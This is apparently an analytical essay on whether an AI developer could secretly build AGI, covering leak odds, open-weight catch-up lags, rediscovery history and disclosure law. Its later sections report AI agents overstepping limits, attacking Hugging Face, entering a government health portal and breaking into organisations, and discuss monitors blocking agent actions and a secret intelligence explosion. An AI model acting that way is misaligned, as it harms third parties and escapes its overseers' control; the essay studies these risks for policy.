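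So a state with strong censorship and thousands of engineers kept the project quiet for years, but outsiders still heard about it before it succeeded. The people who would have been most useful to foreign intelligence were the easiest to identify. ASML knew who its former engineers were and could have noticed when several of them stopped answering messages. AI has a similarly small group of experts, as Scher points out, and if a state recruited 50 of the best-known ones, their absence would be noticeable.

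### The secrets that nobody has found

Any such list leaves out the projects that never came to light. Nobody knows how many there were, but they were probably more like GCHQ's discovery than the Manhattan Project. If GCHQ had stayed silent in 1997, historians would have credited public-key cryptography entirely to the outsiders who published it, and would have had no reason to ask whether a spy agency had discovered it first. Failed secret projects are also likely to be missing, because the people involved have little to boast about and nobody else has a reason to look.

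The historical record is even less useful for judging secrets that last only a few months, because nobody records them as successful conspiracies. AI companies routinely train a model months before announcing it, and a secret AGI of the kind Kokotajlo describes would start out the same way.

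## How quickly others match a breakthrough

A company gains little by hiding its AGI for six months if a rival builds one in that time. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that any breakthrough in AI will be "widely disseminated really quickly", probably within industry first. One of his reasons is that once people know something is possible, they will think it worth their time to do it too, even if nobody tells them how. The other is that researchers change employers and take what they know with them, which he thinks explains much of Silicon Valley's success.

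### AlphaGo and the people who change jobs

LeCun's example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. He said that others reproduced it within three months without particularly detailed information, but the record doesn't support this. DeepMind described AlphaGo's neural networks and search method at length in a *Nature* paper in January 2016. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. That November the Japanese program Zen lost a match to the veteran champion Cho Chikun. Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, won the main computer Go tournament in March 2017, a year after the Lee Sedol match. DeepMind published the next version, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, and LeCun's own employer, Facebook, took more than six months to release its reproduction, ELF OpenGo, in May 2018.

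So others, working from a published recipe, needed roughly six months to a year. That is still fast, but two to four times as long as LeCun remembered.

Facebook's earlier work on Go supports him better. In November 2015 two of its researchers described a program called Darkforest that combined a neural network with a search through possible moves, as AlphaGo did. DeepMind had already beaten a professional player the month before but hadn't announced it. Darkforest played only as well as a strong amateur, so Facebook had found part of the method without matching the result.

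Hiring researchers from rivals may also have helped Meta catch up. Its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. That summer it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some for enormous sums, and in April 2026 it released a new model, Muse Spark. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, scores 155.3. Meta also spent a great deal on chips, so nobody can say how much of the recovery was due to the new staff.

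### How far behind are open-weight models?

The catch-up lag is the time between one developer showing a capability and another matching it. Most studies measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI has done this several times. In October 2025, it took each score on its index that both kinds of model had reached since January 2023 and measured how much later the open-weight models had reached it. In May 2026, it instead took the best open-weight model available on each day since the start of the year and looked for the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better.

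Others have studied particular skills or periods. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 computer-security tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's security index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate benchmarks for each period of AI development and measures how long open-weight models took to match the model that began that period. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the lag in days for individual releases. A 2026 analysis on an online forum compared eight private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, with nine public ones.

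| Study | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Computer security | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
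| Cloutier and colleagues | Reasoning models, from September 2024 | 8.5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Models for long computer tasks, from November 2025 | 4.8–6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The companies that close these gaps are often much poorer than the ones they follow. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and it was probably the best open-weight model at the time.

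A small hidden lab can therefore start from a free model that is several months behind the best, but it still needs the hardware to run that model. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, another leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

### Why the figures differ

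Much of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's four-month lag would become six months if an open-weight model had to score higher than the closed one, instead of just not scoring significantly lower. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty in both scores is larger than the difference between them, so Kimi K2.6 may count as having caught up under the looser definition even though it scored lower.

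Estimates of how long it took to match the same model can differ widely. In the forum analysis, DeepSeek's R1 passed several score thresholds in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview, the first version of OpenAI's o1. Cloutier and colleagues combine four benchmarks into one score, and on that score DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which it did with a new version of R1 in May 2025.

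Open-weight models look further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. This could be because developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score on that benchmark more than its general ability. Some of the difference may also come from how the models are tested. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work less well than the original.

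Models also catch up faster in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short security tasks, but it matched only a seven-month-old closed model on AISI's simulated network attacks, which take many more steps.

These studies disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues think it halves with each new period, while the forum analysis found that it was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since. The halving estimate is based on three periods and depends on which model began each one. If the latest period started with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, the lag nearly halved, from 8.5 months to 4.8. If it started with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which did better on the benchmarks, the lag fell only to six months.

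### How long the leader stays ahead

A hidden lab's most dangerous rivals are other rich companies with closed models, which catch up sooner. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead in that time, a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

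Seven weeks is too short for a company to study a rival's new model, work out how it was made, and train and test a better one. The company that takes the lead must already have been building its model when its rival's came out. So leads are short mostly because several companies are working on the same things at the same time, and copying plays a smaller part than LeCun's account suggests. Keeping a breakthrough secret therefore wouldn't stop a rival already working on the same thing from matching it.

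But the index, like METR's chart, only ranks models that outsiders can test, so a company could be further ahead in private.

### What a hidden lab would withhold

All of these lags start on the day a model becomes public. If a lab kept its model secret, rivals would not know that the new ability was possible, and they could not test the model or train their own models on its answers. The figures therefore can't show how long a real secret would last.

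Even for released models, the measured lag depends on whether it is counted from release or from the end of training. Epoch AI says open-weight models took about 14 months after GPT-4's release to match it. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so the lag from the end of training was about 21 months.

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. Cloutier and colleagues consider it one reason no advance stays secret for long. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. If distillation is important for matching a breakthrough, copies should be weakest in the skills that the original model's answers do not show.

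AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have published results that seem to fit this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 old flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, scored 76.2% on average and gained full control in 20 cases. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and never gained full control. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests of this kind, so anyone distilling its models would have got few useful examples. Kimi K3 was much closer to the American models on general benchmarks.

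A simpler explanation, though, is that the American models had made some of their largest jumps in computer security in April 2026, only a few months before the test. AISI had already warned that its lag figures didn't predict how soon open-weight models would repeat those jumps. The results for GLM-5.2 are also evidence against copying. If Z.ai had relied on copying, its model should have been further behind in security than overall, but CAISI judged that its overall abilities were like those of a six-month-old closed model and its security skills like those of a four-month-old one.

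It is harder to measure how much rivals gain from knowing that something works. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret and hid its full reasoning from users, but it published charts showing that the model performed better when it was given more time to reason. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. The charts may have helped, but to release a model that soon after, DeepSeek was probably working on the idea before it saw them.

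### Independent rediscovery

Better evidence on true secrets comes from independent rediscovery, where two groups reach the same result without learning it from each other. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the telephone and natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes close to inevitable once a culture has the necessary knowledge and a need for it.

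Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that multiple discovery is the normal case and that discoveries made by only one person need explaining. Many scientists drop a project when they read that somebody else has finished it, so a discovery may look like one person's work only because that person published first. If a lab keeps its breakthrough secret, its rivals don't have this reason to stop working on the same problem.

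Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 cases of multiple discovery. The discoveries were no more than a year apart in about a fifth of the cases and at least ten years apart in about a third. The long gaps are relevant to secrecy because the later discoverer had evidently not heard of the earlier discovery. A discovery published where nobody reads it is almost as well hidden as one kept secret, and some stayed hidden this way for decades.

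The main objection to such lists is that they treat loosely similar results as the same. Ogburn and Thomas list five inventors of the steamboat, but James Rumsey's boat pumped a jet of water out of its stern and Robert Fulton's had paddle wheels. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen scientists who had supposedly discovered the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850. He concluded that they had said quite different things, which became one principle only in hindsight.

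This objection is serious for a historian who wants to know whether Fulton's boat was inevitable. It matters less for a hidden lab, because the lab loses its lead if a rival reaches the same ability by a different method. But it still matters to the lab if the rival's loosely similar result is much weaker, as Darkforest was.

These lists also leave out discoveries that only one person ever made, so we can't tell from them how common rediscovery is. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, tried to estimate this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. By chance alone, 184 apples should have two hands on them and 61 should have three. Merton and Barber had found close to these numbers, with 179 double discoveries and 51 triple ones.

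In Price's model, 1,000 people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples, which represent discoveries. The chance that nobody else reaches for your apple is (1 − 1/1,000)⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%, so a hidden lab's new idea would have about a 63% chance of being found by somebody else too. But Price chose the number of apples and people himself, and the model ignores time. AI researchers also don't choose ideas at random. They mostly work on the same few problems, which makes them more likely to find the same obvious idea and less likely to find the same strange one.

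### Secrets that others found for themselves

Public-key cryptography is the best-documented case of secret work that outsiders repeated without any hint. James Ellis and his colleagues at GCHQ made three separate advances, and each has its own lag:

| Advance | At GCHQ | In public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea that two people need not share a secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
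| A method based on multiplying large prime numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

In 1974, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, also found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel. Very few people outside governments worked on cryptography then, yet several of them had the idea within a few years of one another.

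The case also supports LeCun's point about knowing what is possible. Clifford Cocks was new to GCHQ when a colleague told him about Ellis's idea, and by his own account he found a way to make it work in about half an hour. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found the same method within months of reading Diffie and Hellman's paper. In both cases the hard part was coming up with the question. A lab that hides an answer but lets people find out what it is working on may therefore have given them most of what they need to find the answer themselves.

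Another secret from the same field lasted much longer. By 1974, IBM's engineers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They designed a new encryption standard to resist it and, at the request of the US National Security Agency, kept the reason secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990, about 16 years later. Looking only at public-key cryptography would therefore make rediscovery seem more reliable than it is.

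Far more people are looking for breakthroughs in AI than were in cryptography in the 1970s, so we would expect rivals to match one sooner. The best example is from the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, a contest for the world's strongest school students. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both companies used general language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. A year earlier, DeepMind had reached only silver, using systems that worked in a formal computer language.

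Neither company could have copied the other's model, because neither had released one that could do this. But the announcements came so close together because of the date of the contest. If one company had gained the ability in March and the other only in July, the results would have looked the same. Each company also knew the other was working on mathematics, and both relied on published research about training models to reason step by step. So the case is good evidence that two leading companies were within months of each other, but weak evidence that they were within days.

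In November 2025, four months after those announcements, DeepSeek released an open-weight model that also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing it could be done.

### When companies stop publishing

Ogburn and Thomas thought that discoveries become likely once enough people share the necessary knowledge. If they were right, rediscovery should slow down when people stop sharing it. The two companies at the Olympiad could build on the same methods because Google had published the transformer in 2017, and Google and OpenAI had both published research on step-by-step reasoning in 2022 and 2023.

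In 2020, AI companies seemed unlikely to stop publishing their research. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, observed that small teams with far fewer resources soon reproduced the work of large organisations, partly because AI researchers expected one another to publish. She thought companies had strong reasons to stay open because secrecy would make recruiting harder. The leading American companies have since become much more secretive, but they can still hire the people they want.

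Suppose a hidden lab has made a discovery that each of three rivals would need 12 months to make on average, with the same chance of success every month. The first rival will succeed after about four months on average. If it publishes, the other two get the result at once, but if it keeps the result secret, the last of them will succeed about 22 months from the start on average. Secrecy among the rivals therefore doesn't change how soon the first one matches the hidden lab, but it delays the last one by about 18 months.

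The example assumes that all the rivals start with the same knowledge. After a few private discoveries they no longer do, and some may not even know there is a next step to look for. Researchers who change employers reduce this gap in knowledge, because someone who moves from OpenAI to Meta brings some of the missing steps along. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai also reduce it, because they still publish their models and a good deal about how they made them.

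Without this exchange, some companies could get far ahead of others by luck alone. If equally good labs each made one important discovery a year on average and shared none of them, then after three years about a fifth of the labs would have made five or more, and about a fifth would have made one or none.

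## What AI companies already keep from the public

AI companies have trained models in private for years, and how long they kept quiet about them gives some idea of how long one could stay silent about an AGI. In the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo guesses that three to nine months pass between a capability existing and its announcement. He lists no cases to support this, but outsiders can now roughly date several.

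In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck gives a lower figure. He estimated how far into the future he would have to see to learn as much as he would by joining a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. His median guess was 2.5 months, and company staff he asked gave similar answers. But Buck often talks to people at these companies and hears their gossip, so someone who only reads the news would have to see further ahead. He also counts only information that would help to make AI safer, and a company could hide a strong model for a long time without hiding much information of that kind. The two estimates measure different things, so both could be right.

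### Nine models and when outsiders heard of them

Each model in this table must have existed by the first date listed for it, and some probably worked earlier.

| Model | Existed by | Outsiders knew by | Outsiders could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Q*, later o1 (OpenAI) | November 2023 | November 2023, from a leak | September 2024 |
| Olympiad mathematics model (OpenAI) | July 2025 | July 2025 | Not for months |
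| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | March 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026, about 50 organisations |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | November 2026 | Unreleased |
| Model 3 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | November 2026 | Unreleased |
| Model 4 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | November 2026 | Unreleased |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | September 2026, from the press | Release shelved |
| Model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts (OpenAI) | October 2026 | October 2026 | Unreleased |

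GPT-4 is the clearest case of a hidden capability. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before releasing the model. For the last five weeks before the release, some people were using GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft had built an early version into its Bing chatbot. Microsoft confirmed this only on the day of the release.

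Buck says OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, but Reuters named the project at the start of that period, in November 2023. OpenAI had an early result on school-level mathematics then, not the finished model. It did keep the method secret, and Buck has heard that it wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about the method.

An idea can stay hidden more completely than a model. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the better rule for dividing training compute between model size and the amount of training text before DeepMind published it in 2022. If he is right, some OpenAI staff knew that the rule their company had published in 2020 was wrong while outsiders kept using it.

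OpenAI announced its Olympiad model's result within days of the contest but said it would not release the model for months. Acharya and Delaney wrote at the time, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, that such a delay was not unusual. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the model had been able to solve Olympiad problems before the contest.

Companies' public statements are often too vague to show when a model was trained. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released one version in June 2024 and an improved one in October, and he didn't make clear which he meant, so the delay between training and release could have been anywhere from two to nine months.

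Anthropic was quicker with Mythos Preview, publishing test results about a month after its staff began using the model. Buck thinks competition has shortened these delays. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because no rival was close, and he doubts it could do so now.

The public took longer to learn about Anthropic's next models. METR revealed Models 2, 3 and 4 on 5 November 2026, when it published a study of the company's research. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training Model 2 in July, three to four months earlier. The models' names stand in for Anthropic's internal codenames. METR also lists a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

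Outsiders heard about GPT-6.1 Astra from the press. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

OpenAI itself drew attention to its unreleased mathematics model by publishing 722 manuscripts the model had produced. Outside mathematicians could check the proofs without access to the model, but they couldn't find out what else it could do.

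Companies are known to have hidden a model's existence for at least three months in only two of the nine cases, GPT-4 and Model 2. Q* leaked almost at once. Mythos Preview, Model 3 and Model 4 stayed unknown for somewhere between a few weeks and three months. For the remaining three models, the starting date is too uncertain to tell how long they were hidden. Companies restricted access far more often. The general public had to wait months for GPT-4, o1 and the Olympiad model, and still had no access to the other six in early November 2026. No company has published its full training method for any of the nine.

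The delays outsiders can measure fit the lower part of Kokotajlo's range better than the upper part. But the table can only include models that outsiders eventually heard about, so the true average delay is probably longer.

### Learning about a model without being able to test it

Outsiders who know that a model exists may still not know how good it is or how the company made it. Anthropic gave METR much of this information for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the published text. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that something important was missing, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the removed material was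 hard to describe without revealing it.

In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that an account of what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to redact, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

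A company can also mislead the public without saying anything false. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR had read a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the estimate was.

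Readers of the public version also couldn't judge for themselves whether Anthropic had reached one of its own warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

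Outsiders who see only released models may misjudge how fast the field is moving. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos. Including Anthropic's newest internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. That change is small compared with the uncertainty, since the second figure has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

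Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of the companies had the right to approve the final report. If one of the four had secretly built an AGI, it would have had to give METR access to it, lie about which model was its most capable, or decline to take part.

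A company could drop out of METR's review at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR had agreed not to tell anyone. METR also admits that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected decisions such as how hard to resist redactions. The terms vary between reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a shorter review in October 2026, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

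### How long companies take to report incidents

AI companies decide when to announce a model, and unplanned incidents can also take months to be disclosed or confirmed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government heard about it in September. Google's Gemini was involved in intrusions in May, which were confirmed only in September, after a press report. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of which dated back to April.

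These delays of three or four months are about as long as the one for Model 2. The companies may not have been silent on purpose all that time, because a company may not notice at first what its agents have done. For example, by OpenAI's account, its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were likely to blame.

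The public can learn of an AI incident from the victim before the developer knows about it. A company with a secret AGI would face this risk, because it could keep its staff quiet but not the owner of a website its system had broken into. But the victim might not be able to tell which model was responsible, or that it was unannounced.

### Would companies release a model that can do AI research?

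In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to reserve a growing number of their best systems for their own use (internal deployment), perhaps for as long as those systems were in service.

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. They asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, and three of these thought it would vary by company.

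Field and colleagues also give a higher figure: 17 of all 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. That count may include people who thought companies would sell a weaker version and keep the best one.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would also help competitors. People in ten interviews mentioned the shortage of chips, since a chip that serves customers can't be used for research at the same time. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, the company would have to sell that computing for ten times its cost to earn as much from customers. This holds only while the company is short of chips and has enough good research to run on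 them. People in six interviews raised the danger that others would misuse or copy the model.

People who expected public release mostly cited money, which came up in ten interviews. A start-up founder said the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. In seven interviews, people expected governments to step in, and one researcher at a frontier company imagined an FBI raid. Only three interviews included LeCun's argument that secrets would get out anyway as staff changed jobs and rivals made the same discoveries.

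These numbers are a weak guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most did not take part. Some participants came through personal contacts. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts for the counts of how many participants held each expectation.

The events of 2026 fit the mixed answers best. Companies sell models that can do a good deal of AI research, and Anthropic has been using stronger ones that outsiders can't buy. One PhD student in the study expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and use its outputs to train the cheaper models they sell. This would bring in the revenue investors want while keeping the company's best system from competitors.

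### What the law requires

In 2025, lawmakers began requiring companies to report on models they use internally. California's SB 53, signed that year, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a document explaining how they assess and limit the risk that their own use of their models could cause a catastrophe, including the risk of a model getting around the people and systems that oversee it. Every three months, they must also send a confidential summary of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services.

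New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements, including confidential quarterly summaries. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign it describe how they have used each model, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models. The regulator is the EU's AI Office.

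*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal models a company must disclose or make public. SB 53 doesn't directly require an outside test either. A company could obey the law and still keep an AGI secret from the public. It would have to tell the Office of Emergency Services about any catastrophic risk from using the system, and an attentive official might guess that the company had an AGI. Even if the company wrote candid summaries, it could keep the AGI secret from California's officials for about three months, and vague summaries might hide it for longer.

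Some older laws may also apply. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them, "deploy" could cover a company's use of its own system, even one it never released. This depends on how courts and regulators interpret the word.

Incident reports are due much sooner than quarterly summaries. Under SB 53 a company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is.

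These deadlines apply to few incidents, at least in California. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), companies have to report an incident under SB 53 only if it involves deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. An incident counts as a catastrophe only if it involves at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. An incident in which an agent enters a government portal but hurts nobody probably falls well below these thresholds, so California might never have heard of it.

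On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of their models. He published the recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main ones:

- The state would set safety standards for all AI companies.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of incident.
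- The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.
- The state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors.
- Independent testers would examine models during training and development as well as after release.

Independent testing would limit secrecy the most, because outsiders would see a model before its developer had decided whether to announce it. But these measures are only recommendations, and the tests would need new legislation.

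### Proposals for more disclosure

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use of them changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or independent evaluators would get the details. They would start with four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for in its models, and how does it plan to respond?
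2. How far do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards does it use for the internal models?
4. What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

An honest answer to the second question would reveal a hidden lead. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that companies disclose how much of their internal computing goes to these models, since a sudden rise could mean that AI was doing more of the research. A rival who saw such a rise might race harder, so they would let companies give only rounded figures or tell only regulators.

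IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. A company that trained an AGI and started using it between two quarterly reports would therefore have to disclose it. Information about threats posed by the company's own staff would go only to regulators.

All these reports depend on the company telling the truth. Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders can't fully check a report without access to the models, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would stay on record. That may be true of routine reports. A company that had an AGI and feared being shut down would have a much stronger incentive to mislead. It might also expect that by the time anyone found out, it would be too far ahead for the record to matter.

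Kokotajlo wants disclosure that is harder to fake. Once a company's models reached agreed scores, the company would publish its best internal results on every ability of interest. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish its argument that its systems were safe and let its staff criticise that argument in public without asking permission.

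Kokotajlo used to think that such openness would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He wants companies to publish what their systems can do, not how they built them, so McCandlish's warning about a roadmap is a weaker objection than it seems. Giving 10,000 researchers access is harder to defend, since any of them could train a copy on the model's answers, but it would prevent the company from hiding what its model could do.

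## What changes when AI systems do the research

Building AGI in secret is hard mostly because it requires people. A large staff is likely to leak, and a small one lacks the specialists and the time to do it. If AI systems did most of the research, a company could do the work of an enormous staff while very few people knew about it.

### The argument for a secret intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that they soon surpass people in nearly every field. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 forum post, asks whether a company could go through one without telling anybody. It argues only that an intelligence explosion might well be secret if it came, and doesn't try to show that one is coming.

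The post describes a company whose AI systems can replace most of its engineers and researchers, leaving a very small team of scientists to direct thousands of AI workers. The company can store and read everything these workers write, and they can't leave for a rival. It can also limit what its other human staff know and monitor its computers for leaks. After a few months, it has systems far beyond anything the public has seen. The author considers this somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning.

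Some of the motives, such as fear of a public backlash, are ones Kokotajlo lists. The author adds that a company using its best system mainly for research needs customers less, and that its leaders may fear a government takeover if officials learn what they have.

AI systems that do research would also weaken the claim that AGI needs a broad research community. The microprocessor needed three engineers because none of them knew everything required to build it. A language model is trained on text about circuit design, manufacturing and many other subjects, and a company can run many copies of it on different parts of a problem. Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of organisations of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

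This answers Jones's burden of knowledge better than it answers LeCun's claim that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas. Copies of one model have all learned from the same text, so they probably tend to have the same ideas. Ten thousand of them may be much less inventive than ten thousand people who see a problem in different ways.

### Thirty insiders instead of a thousand

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it each year. By the leak formula, a group of 1,000 is almost certain to leak within a year (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is over 99.99%). A group of 30 has about a 26% chance of leaking in that time (1 − 0.99³⁰), or 14% if it only has to keep the secret for six months.

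Assuming that each person has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year overstates the company's risk. Known leaks from AI companies suggest a rate nearer 1 in 1,000, which is probably still too high. At that rate, the chance that at least one person leaks within a year is 3% for a group of 30 and 63% for a group of 1,000.

The formula counts only people, but AI systems can also reveal a project. The 2025 post assumes that AI systems can't leave their workplace, but OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) gives an idea of the scale of the problem. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action in advance. Of more than a billion decisions in a month, it blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000.

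Most of those actions probably had nothing to do with contacting outsiders. But if a monitor missed one bad action for every thousand it stopped, about 20 a month would get through. A project with 30 people and 30,000 agents may therefore be more likely to leak than the formula suggests.

### Objections and replies

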